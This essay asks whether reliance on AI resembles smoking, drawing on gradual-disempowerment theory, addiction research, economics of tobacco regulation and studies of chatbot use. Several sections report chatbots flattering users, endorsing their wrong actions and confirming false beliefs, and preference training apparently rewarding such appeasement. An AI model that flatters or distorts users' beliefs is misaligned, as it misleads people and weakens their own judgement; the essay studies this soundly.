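# Harms People Choose and Enjoy: Is Dependence on AI Like Smoking?

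## What the comparison with smoking claims

AI dependence is reliance on artificial intelligence for tasks, decisions or company, to the point where going without it is difficult or distressing. Researchers worry about how it may affect the person who relies on AI, and some worry more about a society in which nearly everyone does. They expect people to lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces them, rather than in a sudden takeover, and they call this gradual disempowerment. People compare AI dependence to smoking because smoking is the best-known harm that people chose, enjoyed and found hard to give up, and because governments still managed to reduce it.

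Ruth, an invented example, runs a small lettings office. She first asks a chatbot to tidy her emails to tenants. It does this well, so she has it summarise leases, then rank repair requests, then recommend which applicants should get a flat. She checks everything for the first few weeks, finds few mistakes, and gradually stops checking. By the end of the year she approves most recommendations from her phone and gets home an hour earlier. There she uses the same program to plan meals and draft awkward messages to her sister. Her landlords are content. If someone offered to take the chatbot away, she would refuse, with good reason.

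Nothing has gone wrong that Ruth could point to. But a tenant behind on the rent, who might once have changed Ruth's mind, now gets a courteous letter whose terms Ruth has not thought about. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) focuses on this lapse in checking. Its central claim is that a system that can only talk gains power over events at the rate its user stops second-guessing it. A test before launch may show that no single answer can do much harm, but the user's trust keeps changing after launch, and so does the harm an answer can do.

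Ruth's deference does not prove that she is worse off. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models in practice, concerns situational disempowerment, in which a person's beliefs become less accurate or their judgements and actions depart from their own values. On that account, deference is neither a sure sign of disempowerment nor a problem in itself. If the chatbot recommends the tenants Ruth would have picked anyway, little changes except that she does an hour's less work a day. If it steers her towards people she would, on reflection, have turned down, she loses something she cares about, though she may be just as pleased.

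### The gradual disempowerment argument

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend the worry from one office to a whole civilisation. They ask why economies and governments serve people as well as they do. Part of the answer is that people steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. The rest is that these institutions need people to run, which Kulveit and colleagues think is easy to miss because nobody has ever seen them run without people. Shops stock coffee because customers have money, and customers have money mainly because someone needs their work. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, and have to keep them at least tolerably willing. States that can live on oil revenue tend to answer less to their citizens.

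AI could remove the need for human workers. When earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, workers moved on to others, and labour's share of US national income has stayed near 60% for over a century. A machine that can do nearly all mental work would compete for the new jobs too. Most income would then no longer go to workers. Governments could fund themselves by taxing AI profits, and an automated police force would have no officers who might refuse an order.

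People would bring this about themselves, without any AI system having to scheme for it, because each replacement looks attractive when someone makes it. A firm gets cheaper and faster work, and may lose out to rivals if it declines. A ministry gets quicker administration, and a lonely person gets patience and affection at any hour. The economy might boom while people's share of influence over it shrank, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that prosperity to mask the loss. In their worse scenario, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy where they are no longer much needed.

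Kulveit and colleagues doubt that a healthy institution could rescue a failing one, since power in one area can be used to gain power in another. Their example is the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its money to shape both government policy and public attitudes.

All of this is reasoning about what would follow if AI displaced people on a large scale, and it includes no measured losses. It is also a long step from Ruth to the whole economy, but *Who's in Charge?* supplies a plausible link. Before people have to compete with fully autonomous AI, they will probably compete with teams of people and AI, such as Ruth and her chatbot. If those teams win on speed and cost while their decisions drift away from what people value, a growing share of important work will drift away from it too.

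### Three things people call AI dependence

Evidence about one form of AI dependence may reveal little about another. Ruth relies on AI for tasks. She could still run the office without it, only more slowly, although years of cognitive offloading (using an outside aid to reduce mental work) might leave her less able to do so.

People can also depend on AI through emotional attachment. Kulveit and colleagues point to AI romantic partners and to the growing number of people who describe general-purpose models as close friends. Stopping would distress these users, whereas Ruth would lose time.

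A society's institutions can also come to rely on AI, so that a tax office, a court or an army could not function without it. No citizen can end this reliance by giving up AI. A smoker's craving is somewhat like the distress of a person who loses an AI companion, and less like Ruth's inconvenience. It is hard to see any likeness between the craving and a court's reliance on software, but the gradual disempowerment argument is mostly about institutional reliance.

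Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that even deep institutional reliance on AI is not the same as permanent disempowerment. People who delegate a great deal may still keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. The loss becomes permanent only when people have no realistic way to reverse it. Anyone who argues that dependence leads to catastrophe therefore has to explain separately how it would become irreversible.

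### Smoking and its costs

Nicotine is addictive, so smokers can remain attached to cigarettes even when they want to stop. The diseases smoking causes appear decades after people start. Americans smoked 54 cigarettes per person in 1900 and 4,345 in 1963, according to the CDC's *Achievements in Public Health, 1900-1999* (1999). The lung cancer death rate among men was 4.9 per 100,000 in 1930, which would have given someone judging cigarettes by that figure little to worry about. By 1990 the rate was 75.6, although consumption had been falling since the 1960s.

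Economists sort such harms by who bears them. An internality is a harm that people impose on their own future selves and do not fully weigh when they choose, as when a teenager takes up cigarettes and dies of lung cancer at sixty. The CDC estimated in 1999 that half of those who go on smoking will die of a disease that smoking causes. If a smoker knew the odds and judged the pleasure worth them, the harm would not be an internality.

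Second-hand smoke is the standard example of an externality, a cost or benefit that one person's choice imposes on others. It causes lung cancer and asthma in people who never chose to smoke. One study that the CDC cites found cotinine, a substance the body makes from nicotine, in the blood of 87.9% of the children and non-smoking adults it covered.

Ruth's case may involve both internalities and externalities. If her judgement declines in a way she did not foresee, that is an internality. The tenant who can no longer persuade her to change her mind bears an externality, and so would everyone else if millions of offices like hers together weakened people's influence over their institutions.

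Smoking is far less common than it was. In the United States, 42.4% of adults smoked in 1965. The preliminary figure for 2025 is 9.1% (Norris, Bottoms-McClain and Adjaye-Gbewonyo, *Early Release of Selected Estimates*, 2026). In Great Britain, 45% of adults smoked cigarettes in 1974 (Office for National Statistics (ONS), *Smoking*, 2013). *Adult smoking habits in the UK* (ONS, October 2026) gives 2025 figures of 9.8% for the United Kingdom and, from a different survey, 8.7% for Great Britain. Taxes, smoking bans, public campaigns and a change in manners contributed to the decline.

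These figures count only cigarettes, and many people have kept using nicotine. Between 2017 and 2023, the number of American adults who smoked only cigarettes fell by about 6.8 million, while the number who used only e-cigarettes rose by about 7.2 million, according to the CDC's *Notes from the Field*. Overall use of tobacco products, which the CDC defines to include e-cigarettes, did not change.

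### Five separate claims

Anyone who likens AI dependence to smoking makes several claims at once:

1. People enjoy the product and would not willingly give it up.
2. Using it forms a habit.
3. It does damage, to its users or to others.
4. Someone profits from its use and so has a reason to encourage it.
5. Known measures reduce its use, even among people who like it.

Cigarettes give pleasure, form a habit, make money for companies and do damage. People also enjoy coffee, form a habit and pay companies for it, but almost nobody campaigns against it, because the damage is missing. AI could likewise be enjoyable, habit-forming and profitable without giving anyone a reason to interfere. The comparison therefore depends mostly on the claim about damage, which is also where AI and cigarettes look least alike.

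Few people dispute that users enjoy AI, but the evidence on habit is early. The University of British Columbia's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* describes research presented in 2026 at CHI, a conference on how people interact with computers, which suggests that some users develop addictive patterns and that chatbot design could be partly to blame. *If AI Is Addictive, Where Does The Responsibility Lie* (2026), a commentary in Claims Journal, is more guarded, noting that medicine does not formally recognise generative AI as addictive and that researchers are still gathering evidence.

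A commentary in Psychiatric Times (2025) likens dependence on chatbots to dependence on drugs but argues that the harms differ. It predicts that drugs will always kill many more people each year than chatbots do, yet it considers chatbots the more fundamental risk because they threaten the survival of the species. These claims are hard to reconcile, since a threat to the species is also a threat to a great many lives. Still, the commentary brings out a real difference, because the case against cigarettes rests on deaths that doctors have counted, while much of the case against AI rests on an outcome that has not happened.

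Tobacco and AI companies both clearly profit from dependence, though perhaps in different ways. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes how tobacco companies had to spend money to influence policy and public opinion. An AI company might gain influence simply because customers follow its product's advice. One anonymous expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 specialists' views, imagined people handing key decisions to tools owned by the top two AI companies, which would increase those companies' influence over everyone who did so.

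The remaining claim is about remedies, where smoking offers the most encouragement because officials know which measures cut cigarette use. Kulveit and colleagues write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment. But these are different problems, since a measure might well persuade people like Ruth to use chatbots less without changing how much courts and ministries rely on AI.

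### What an analogy can show

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study from the American policy research organisation RAND, examines how far such comparisons can be trusted. It compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption products and genetic engineering, chosen mainly because influential people were already proposing to borrow from the way governments and industry had handled them. Vermeer listed what each technology shares with AI and where it differs, then asked which of its features the old rules had relied on. Tobacco is not among the four, but the same method can be applied to it.

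Nuclear technology and AI both have civilian and military uses, both demand rare expertise, and some people fear that either could end civilisation. But efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons concentrated on physical things that inspectors can track, such as fissile material, weapons tests and missiles. The end products of AI development are digital code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Unless someone finds a physical thing to control in AI, the nuclear rules offer limited help. Encryption is closer to AI in this respect, and American export controls failed to stop encryption software and the knowledge behind it from spreading.

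Vermeer concludes that AI resembles all four examples but matches none of them, so which lessons apply depends on what AI turns out to be. Nuclear-style controls might suit AI that is dangerous, expensive to build and tied to equipment that governments can monitor. If the risks prove small, lighter arrangements like the internet's would be enough. The comparisons people use influence what regulators take up and how courts respond, according to *AI is Like…*, the Institute for Law & AI's review of metaphors for AI.

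A measure that worked on cigarettes is a model for AI only if AI shares the feature that made it work. Indoor smoking bans were justified in large part because smoke drifts to other people in the room. They are a model for AI only if one person's dependence affects others in a comparable way, which similarities in pleasure or habit cannot show.

Even without such a match, the history of smoking shows that large populations can give up a product many people enjoyed, over several decades. It also gives us reason to look for harm that appears long after a habit begins, though we need evidence about AI itself to know whether it causes such harm.

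## The view that AI dependence is an enjoyable, habit-forming harm

Some people think a chatbot can hook its users much as a cigarette does. Users come back because each exchange gives them something they want, and in time they find it hard to stop. The harm builds up slowly, and they do not notice it while they are enjoying themselves. The company gains from every return visit. On this view, users' enjoyment of a chatbot is no evidence that it is good for them, since smokers enjoy cigarettes too.

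People who hold this view tend to compare chatbots with drugs in general. The Psychiatric Times commentary likens free chatbots to a drug pusher handing out samples at the schoolyard, with the money coming later from advertising, users' data and business licences. It acknowledges that many people use drugs without becoming addicted. In CNA's *If AI is addictive, who is responsible* (2026), an academic argues that a significant amount of data links heavy chatbot use to behaviour associated with addiction. Cigarettes are a stricter test than drugs in general, because scientists know in detail how nicotine creates dependence and can check whether each step has a counterpart in AI use.

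### How nicotine creates dependence

Inhaled nicotine reaches the brain in well under a minute. There it triggers the release of dopamine, which reinforces whatever the person has just done. The speed matters a great deal, since few people become addicted to nicotine patches, which deliver the drug slowly through the skin.

With repeated doses of nicotine, the receptors respond less and the brain grows more of them. The same dose then has less effect, which is called tolerance. A first cigarette often makes people dizzy or sick, while someone who has smoked for years can smoke twenty a day and feel fairly normal.

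The body clears half of its nicotine about every two hours. As the level drops, a regular smoker becomes irritable, anxious and unable to concentrate, and the next cigarette relieves these symptoms. Much of the pleasure of smoking is therefore relief from discomfort that earlier cigarettes caused. Withdrawal is usually worst in the first week after quitting and mostly fades within a month.

Someone who smokes twenty cigarettes a day, at ten puffs each, gets about two hundred small rewards, many of them with a cup of coffee, during a phone call or at the end of a meal. These occasions become cues that can set off a craving long after withdrawal has passed, which is one reason people relapse.

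Nicotine does little of the killing itself. It keeps people smoking, and other substances in the smoke cause most of the disease.

### Quick reward

A chatbot also rewards its user within seconds, and it can offer far more kinds of reward than nicotine can. In *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed 334 Reddit entries in which people described their own addictive use. They attribute the attraction to how easily users can get exactly what they want, on any subject, by typing a request. The largest group, 125 cases, were absorbed in role-play with invented characters. Another 86 had bonded with a chatbot as a friend or partner, and only 13 were caught up in asking endless questions.

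People often return to AI because it gives good answers, and there is nothing wrong with that. The case for harm is stronger where the thing people enjoy also misleads them, as with sycophancy, a chatbot's habit of agreeing with users and flattering them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. When given 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average.

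Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most lifelike one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. Those who got approval rated themselves 25% more in the right than the others and were 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. They also thought the answers were better and were 13% more likely to say they would return with similar questions. In another experiment, which used imagined disputes, the reply swayed people just as much whether they believed an AI or a person had written it.

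"Dependence" is a strong word for this result, since the experiment measured only whether people said they wanted to return after a single conversation. It also had no neutral chatbot, so it compared approval with criticism, which few people enjoy. The more troubling result is that one pleasant conversation changed what people intended to do about a real quarrel.

If Cheng and colleagues are right, the flattery that keeps people coming back to a chatbot is also what harms them. Cigarettes are different. Nicotine is what addicts smokers, but it is mostly other substances in the smoke that kill them, so a patch can supply nicotine without most of the harm.

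### What users rate highly

*Who's in Charge?*, by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, some of them at the AI company Anthropic, examined ordinary rather than experimental conversations. It covered 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, during one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had AI models sort the conversations. On a test set, the main model's severity ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, which is a loose standard on a scale with only four levels.

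A transcript seldom reveals what a user truly values or does next. Sharma and colleagues therefore looked mainly for the potential for situational disempowerment, and divided it into three kinds:

- **Reality distortion:** the conversation could leave the user with false beliefs, as when a chatbot confirms that the user's relatives are spying on them.
- **Value judgement distortion:** the user lets the chatbot decide moral questions, such as whether a partner is a bad person.
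- **Action distortion:** the user hands over actions that ought to express their own values, for example by sending a lover messages that the chatbot wrote word for word.

Severe cases of each kind turned up in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Reality distortion was the most common, at 0.076%. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential for at least one of these problems, against less than 1% in software development, which accounted for roughly 40% of use. By this measure, Ruth runs less risk having a lease summarised than asking for help with a message to her sister.

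Sharma and colleagues also analyzed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a larger share of thumbs up than average, and this held for all three kinds.

Among conversations that showed signs of actual harm, ratings stayed above average when users had adopted false beliefs, but were well below average when users had acted against their own values on the chatbot's advice. In the December conversations, some people who had sent messages drafted by the AI wrote afterwards that they regretted it instantly, or that "it wasn't me".

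The low ratings are unsurprising, because the researchers identified this kind of harm largely by the regret users expressed, and people who regret a conversation are unlikely to praise it. The high ratings are more informative. Someone who now believes in a plot against them doesn't feel harmed, so their approval doesn't show that they are well. But only some users leave ratings, and each rating covers a whole conversation, so nobody knows whether the same people would have liked a more sceptical answer just as much.

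### Training on approval

These ratings matter beyond the conversations because developers use people's approval to train chatbots. They collect judgements about which of several answers people prefer, train a program called a preference model to predict those choices, and adjust the chatbot until the model scores its answers highly.

Suppose a man asks a chatbot for help with an angry letter to his brother. The chatbot assures him that he is right, he feels better, and he gives the response a thumbs up. A week later his brother is no longer speaking to him, but he is unlikely to go back and change the rating, so the training data reflects his relief but not his regret. Similarly, a tobacco company that chose its blends by asking smokers how much they had enjoyed the last puff would learn nothing about the damage to their lungs.

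Cheng and colleagues think this process has probably already pushed models towards appeasing their users. They add that developers have little reason to prevent this, because flattery brings people back.

Sharma and colleagues tested part of this idea with 360 prompts designed to tempt a model into disempowering answers. They had a Claude model answer each prompt 32 times, then selected the answers rated highest by a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The selected answers were disempowering about as often as the rest. The preference model had therefore not learned to favour disempowering answers, as users' raw ratings suggest it might have, but it did not filter them out either.

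In the rated conversations, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Training may have been making the problem worse, users may have become more willing to confide in a chatbot, or different people may have begun leaving ratings. Sharma and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right.

### Cues, habit and tolerance

Just as a cup of coffee may cue a smoker to light a cigarette, a question, a blank page or a decision may cue someone who relies on AI to use it, and those come up all day.

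Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least once a week, and 74 agreed that they were dependent. These 74 typically used a chatbot in short sessions several times a day, much as people smoke, while the others used one several times a week. Session length did not distinguish the two groups.

One participant said that AI was the first thing they thought of when they had a question, and another felt a need to consult a chatbot before making any decision. Only five of the 74 participants used chatbots for companionship. Participants described their dependence as a mixture of constant use, saving time and handing over their thinking to AI.

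Using a chatbot for work can also lead to a habit of turning to it for comfort. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) argues that most people do not set out to find comfort in a chatbot. For example, someone might ask for help with a tense email and complain about the colleague who caused it. The chatbot replies sympathetically, and the person finds it easier to say a little more next time. Friends may be asleep or busy, or may think less of the person for complaining, but the chatbot is always available.

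Their main evidence is an experiment, run with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for five minutes a day over 28 days. Among those assigned to discuss personal matters, the preference for talking to a human about personal issues fell by 10.3%, and the preference for an AI rose by 11.6%. People who could talk about anything shifted less, by 5.4% and 9.5%. The preferences of people who kept to impersonal subjects hardly changed.

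That last result limits the argument because it suggests that using AI for impersonal work, however often, does not draw people away from each other unless the conversation becomes personal. Such conversations are common. Shi and colleagues report that about a quarter of users in a representative American survey had turned to AI for emotional support. However, the experiment recorded what people said they preferred, not whom they later confided in.

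Tolerance has no clear counterpart in AI use. Shen and colleagues used the psychologist Mark Griffiths's standard list of six components of behavioural addiction, and the symptoms they found on Reddit include all of them except tolerance. The young adults who called themselves dependent did report that their use had increased a lot, but people also use a tool more when it improves or when they find new uses for it. Showing tolerance would require evidence that the same amount of use had come to satisfy people less.

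### Going without

Of the 334 Reddit entries that Shen and colleagues analysed, 197 mentioned symptoms. Among these, 38 described distress at being unable to use a chatbot and 45 described failed attempts to cut down. One person kept deleting and reinstalling the app, and said that doing anything else made their chest hurt. In the Claude study, some heavily reliant users worried about message limits or about losing a conversation, and a few asked the chatbot whether to shower or eat first.

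In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and withdrew GPT-4o, an older model that many users found warmer. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which collected comments in Japanese and English, quotes a Japanese user who compared the old model to a friend and wrote "I cried all morning." According to OpenAI (2026), paying users said they needed more time to move their work over and preferred GPT-4o's style and warmth, so the company brought it back. It retired the model for good on 13 February 2026, by which time only 0.1% of users were choosing it each day. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in late 2025, so even 0.1% could be hundreds of thousands of people.

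Small (2026) reports in *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model* that over 21,000 people signed a petition to save GPT-4o, and that one woman told the BBC she was in tears over the "death" of her AI husband, Barry. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users began building their own copies.

Love and grief were only part of the protest. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined 1,482 posts from the #Keep4o campaign and found that 402, about 27%, expressed a personal bond with the model. Other users had spent a long time learning its quirks and building their work around it, and one called its removal without notice "a huge blow to business". Many objected on principle to a company making the choice for them. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), a larger analysis, also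 found users arguing about notice periods, replacements and their rights as well as companionship.

The protests are good evidence of attachment but poor evidence of anything like nicotine withdrawal, because users still had a newer chatbot in the same app. A smoker whose brand disappears can switch to another, since every brand contains nicotine. These users were mourning a particular companion or missing a particular tool, and the newer chatbot did not replace it.

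METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, came closer to testing life without any AI. In early 2025 it had found that AI tools made experienced software developers 19% slower. From August 2025 it repeated the experiment with 57 developers, 10 of them from the original group. The developers listed their planned tasks, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for.

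This time METR had trouble recruiting because more developers refused to take part, not wanting to work without AI. Of those who did join, between 30% and 50% held back some tasks to avoid having to do them without AI, and one finished none of the tasks that prohibited it. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

METR attributes this mainly to developers now expecting AI to save them a lot of time, not to craving. It thinks cutting the pay from $150 to $50 an hour also discouraged people. Someone who owns a washing machine would also want a lot of money to do without it for a month. The developers' dependence is closer to Ruth's than to a smoker's.

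Some of these developers had taken part in the study in which AI slowed the group down, and one of them was still torn about coming back because "I really like using AI!" So liking a tool does not prove that it helps. However, METR believes the tools probably were speeding developers up by early 2026, which would make their reluctance to work without AI sensible. METR's measurements could not settle this, because the people and tasks that stood to gain most from AI were missing from the experiment.

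### The dispute over "AI addiction"

Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming “AIholic”*, object to the idea of ChatGPT addiction. Researchers have built questionnaires for it by adapting the signs of substance addiction, such as thinking about the product often or feeling uneasy without it. Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues find too little evidence that people with these signs suffer bad consequences or cannot function. Without such evidence, researchers may simply be giving heavy use a medical name. A keen gardener who plans flower beds all day and is restless in winter would show some of the same signs.

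Doctors need evidence of more than enthusiasm to diagnose gaming disorder, a similar problem. The World Health Organization's criteria require that a person has lost control over gaming, puts it ahead of other interests and daily activities, and continues despite harm, typically over a year. In a parallel dispute about social media, *Addictive use of social media scales are not necessarily measuring problematic behavior* (2026) questions scales that are modeled on substance use and reduce everything to one score.

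Shen and colleagues accept that researchers should not turn everyday behaviour into an illness, but reply that leaving real problems undiagnosed also does harm. They offer the kind of evidence the critics found missing. Of the 197 entries that mentioned symptoms, 63 described chatbot use interfering with normal life. One of these came from a person who spent whole days on invented stories at the expense of schoolwork.

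These posts show that some people believe chatbots have seriously disrupted their lives. They don't show how many people believe this, because the researchers searched for posts with words such as "addiction" and "hooked". Nobody examined the writers, and some had problems before they used a chatbot. In 22 cases, the writers mentioned a history of daydreaming so excessive that it interfered with daily life, and a chatbot then made the daydreams more vivid.

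The survey of young adults by Milton and colleagues complicates both sides of the argument. The participants were frequent chatbot users, but the 74 who called themselves dependent mostly disagreed with the questionnaire statements. They typically answered "strongly disagree" when asked whether losing access to chatbots would be unbearable. If the questionnaires simply relabelled heavy use, these frequent users should have scored as addicts.

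Instead, they described reaching for the chatbot before trying to think, and letting it make choices they felt they should make themselves. Some also felt that their abilities were fading, though only measurement can confirm that. An addiction questionnaire is a poor way to detect these problems. Ruth would probably score low on one while still approving tenants from her phone without checking why the chatbot had picked them.

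## The view that a chosen convenience is not an injury

Ruth would deny that anyone has injured her. She chose the chatbot, she could cancel it tomorrow, and it gets her home an hour earlier. Liberals in the tradition of the philosopher John Stuart Mill would accept her judgment, as would many economists, because they hold that adults are usually the best judges of their own good. On this view, anyone who calls Ruth's convenience a harm has to show that she is mistaken by her own standards or that it harms someone else.

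### Mill, Goodin and the smoker

Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) gives the classic statement that society may use force against an adult to protect other people, but not for the adult's own good. In a passage that Gerald Dworkin quotes in *Paternalism*, Mill says nobody may tell an adult what he "shall not do with his life for his own benefit". Friends and officials may still warn, argue and plead. Mill excluded children and made allowance for ignorance. If a man is about to cross a bridge that he doesn't know is unsafe, a passer-by may grab him, because he does not want to fall into the river, but once he knows the danger he may choose to cross.

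By this reasoning, a government may require warnings on cigarette packets, keep cigarettes from children and stop people smoking in a crowded office, but it may not take cigarettes from an adult who knows the risks. The limits on what it may do to the companies are less clear. Mill hesitated over whether someone who makes a living from other people's gambling deserves the same freedom as the gamblers.

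The philosopher Robert Goodin replied in *The Ethics of Smoking* (1989) that smokers often fail to meet Mill's conditions. Many know the statistics but don't believe the risks apply to them, and nicotine makes it hard to quit if they change their minds. Most smokers also started young, and a fifteen-year-old who expects to stop at twenty has not really agreed to smoke for forty years.

Some smokers find this kind of argument insulting. The libertarian magazine Reason quotes the sociologist Anne Wortham, herself a smoker, who thinks campaigners use the word "addiction" to avoid hearing what smokers like and to decide for them.

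Goodin's point about craving applies to few AI users, since most can stop without much distress. His point about ignorance has more force. Smokers in 1989 could look up the risks, and Mill's passer-by knew that the bridge was unsafe, but nobody can yet tell Ruth what ten years of delegating will do to her judgement. This uncertainty is a good reason to study the effects and tell users what is unknown, but a weak reason to take the chatbot away.

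### Rational addiction

Mill's argument is moral. In *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988), the economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy modeled the smoker's choice mathematically and argued that even strong addictions are usually rational. By "rational" they mean that people foresee the later effects of their choices on themselves and follow a consistent plan to maximize their satisfaction over their lives. Someone can be rational in this sense and still care very little about the future.

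A person's satisfaction at any moment, *u*, depends on three quantities:

*u(t) = u[y(t), c(t), S(t)]*

Here *c* is how much of the addictive good the person consumes, *y* is everything else they consume, and *S* is a stock built up by past consumption of the addictive good. Leaving out a term for money spent on changing the stock directly, it grows and shrinks like this:

*dS/dt = c(t) − δS(t)*

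Each cigarette adds to the stock, and a fraction *δ* of the stock fades in each period. If, hypothetically, a tenth faded each day, the stock of someone who smokes 20 cigarettes a day would settle at 200, because the 20 added each day would replace the 20 that fade.

With a harmful good such as cigarettes, greater past consumption leaves a person worse off, through poor health and tolerance, and makes the next cigarette more attractive. Becker and Murphy call a good addictive for a person if consuming more of it now leads that person to consume more later. The smoker in their model knows all this and buys a pack only if the pleasure is worth its "full price", the shop price plus the value of the future harm.

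The same equations describe good habits. Past running makes a jogger enjoy future running more and improves her life in general, so the full price of a run, which includes these later effects, is lower than what she spends on it in money and time. Becker and Murphy count work, music and religion among the things to which people become addicted. Heavy and growing use of AI is therefore not evidence of harm by itself. Ruth is like the jogger if practice with a chatbot makes her a better manager each year, and more like the smoker if it leaves her less able to judge tenants.

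Becker and Murphy drew several predictions from the theory:

- A lasting price rise cuts smoking more in the long run than at first, because the stock takes time to run down. Most earlier estimates implied that a 10% rise would cut consumption by 4% to 5%, while estimates based on their theory gave about 6% in the long run.
- People smoke less as soon as they learn that the price will rise later, since they expect to want fewer cigarettes by then. Someone who lived only for the moment would not react.
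- Strong addictions end abruptly. Moderate smoking is unstable for a heavily addicted person, who tends to drift back up or stop altogether.
- A stressful period, such as a divorce or a war, can leave someone hooked after it has ended.

They also thought smokers' response to health warnings showed foresight. They cited an estimate that smoking per person had been cut by 34% eleven years after the US Surgeon General's 1964 report.

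Critics objected that real addicts are often miserable. Becker and Murphy replied that many people take up an addictive good because they are already unhappy, and would be unhappier without it. They compared smokers who say they want to quit but can't to single people who say they want to marry but haven't. Both, they argued, will act when the benefits sufficiently outweigh the difficulty of changing. This reply makes the theory hard to refute, because almost nothing a smoker could say would count against it. It also dismisses the testimony that would be most useful for telling a welcome habit from an unwelcome one.

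### The value of a cigarette not smoked

If smokers are rational and well informed, they lose something when a measure makes them smoke less. Economists measure this loss as a drop in consumer surplus, the value buyers get from a product beyond the price they pay. This matters in practice in the United States, where agencies have to weigh the costs and benefits of major regulations.

Levy, Norton and Smith (2016), in *Tobacco Regulation and Cost-Benefit Analysis*, trace how the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) struggled to account for the enjoyment smokers lose when they quit. In 2010 the agency proposed graphic warnings on cigarette packets and halved its estimate of smokers' health gains to allow for this loss. Health charities called such a deduction "wholly improper and inappropriate", and an economist hired by tobacco companies called the method arbitrary. The FDA's final analysis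 in 2011 put the deduction at 10% to 93%. For a 2014 proposal covering e-cigarettes and cigars, it used 67% to 84%, and in 2016 it avoided giving a figure.

The economists Frank Chaloupka, Jonathan Gruber and Kenneth Warner wanted no deduction for smokers' lost enjoyment, since most smokers started in their youth and regret it. Reason Foundation's *Consumer Surplus in the FDA's Tobacco Regulations* argues instead that officials must count the whole loss, measured by what smokers buy, because nobody else can judge an adult's enjoyment. The economist Pierre Lemieux accused the FDA and the Australian government, which had introduced plain packaging, of "tampering" with consumer surplus to justify their rules.

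Levy and colleagues think officials should judge a smoking policy by how much smokers would buy if they were fully informed and rational, rather than look for the right percentage to deduct from its health gains. A smoker who is already fully informed and rational has allowed for the damage, so a tax can only make that person worse off. Other smokers may buy too much because they misjudge the risk, underestimate how hard quitting will be or lack self-control.

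Suppose each pack does $4 of damage to a smoker's future health that the smoker doesn't consider, and each dollar of tax per pack leads the smoker to buy 20 fewer packs a year. A $4 tax then cuts 80 packs and avoids $320 of damage. The first pack given up was barely worth its old price to the smoker, and the last was worth nearly $4 more, so the smoker loses an average of $2 a pack, or $160 in total. The tax paid on the remaining packs does not count as a loss, because the government can spend it or give it back.

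| Tax per pack | Packs given up | Unconsidered damage avoided | Enjoyment lost | Net gain | Share of health gain to deduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 40 | $160 | $40 | $120 | 25% |
| $4 | 80 | $320 | $160 | $160 | 50% |
| $6 | 120 | $480 | $360 | $120 | 75% |
| $8 | 160 | $640 | $640 | $0 | 100% |

Levy and colleagues derive a formula in which the share to deduct is *t/2b*, where *t* is the tax and *b* is the size of the smoker's mistake, both in dollars per pack. The FDA's original 50% is correct only when the tax equals the mistake. If the tax is above $8, this smoker would be better off with no tax.

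The example assumes that demand falls in a straight line as the price rises. Levy and colleagues calculate that with a more realistic curve, the enjoyment lost when smoking halves could be about a third smaller. A bigger difficulty is that nobody can observe *b* directly, so people who disagree about smokers' mistakes will also disagree about the answer.

The same reasoning would apply to a rule that limited Ruth's use of a chatbot. Even if she underestimates what the chatbot does to her judgement, it saves her an hour each day, and the rule's supporters would have to subtract that benefit from the good the rule does.

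### Planning to quit tomorrow

Gruber and Köszegi (2001), in *Is Addiction "Rational"?*, tested whether smokers look ahead. American states often pass a cigarette tax some months before it takes effect. Using birth records that note whether the mother smoked, they found that women cut down after a tax was announced but before the price rose, so Becker and Murphy were right that smokers consider the future.

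But people can consider the future and still fail to follow their own plans. In Gruber and Köszegi's alternative, people give extra weight to the present. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that quitting causes 10 units of misery in the month a smoker quits and 13 units of benefit afterwards, and that the smoker counts anything after the current month at 70% of its value. In January, the smoker weighs quitting in February as 7 units of misery against 9.1 of benefit, and plans to quit. In February, the misery counts in full, so the smoker weighs 10 against 9.1 and puts off quitting until March.

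This would explain why so many plans fail. Among American high school seniors who smoked, 56% said they would not be smoking five years later, but only 31% had quit by then. Among those smoking more than a pack a day, the ones who expected to stop were as likely to be smoking five years later as those who did not expect to. Some smokers also penalize themselves, which they would not need to do if they always followed their own plans. In one study, smokers tore up a dollar bill for every cigarette above their daily limit. The Reddit user who kept deleting and reinstalling a chatbot app may have been trying something similar.

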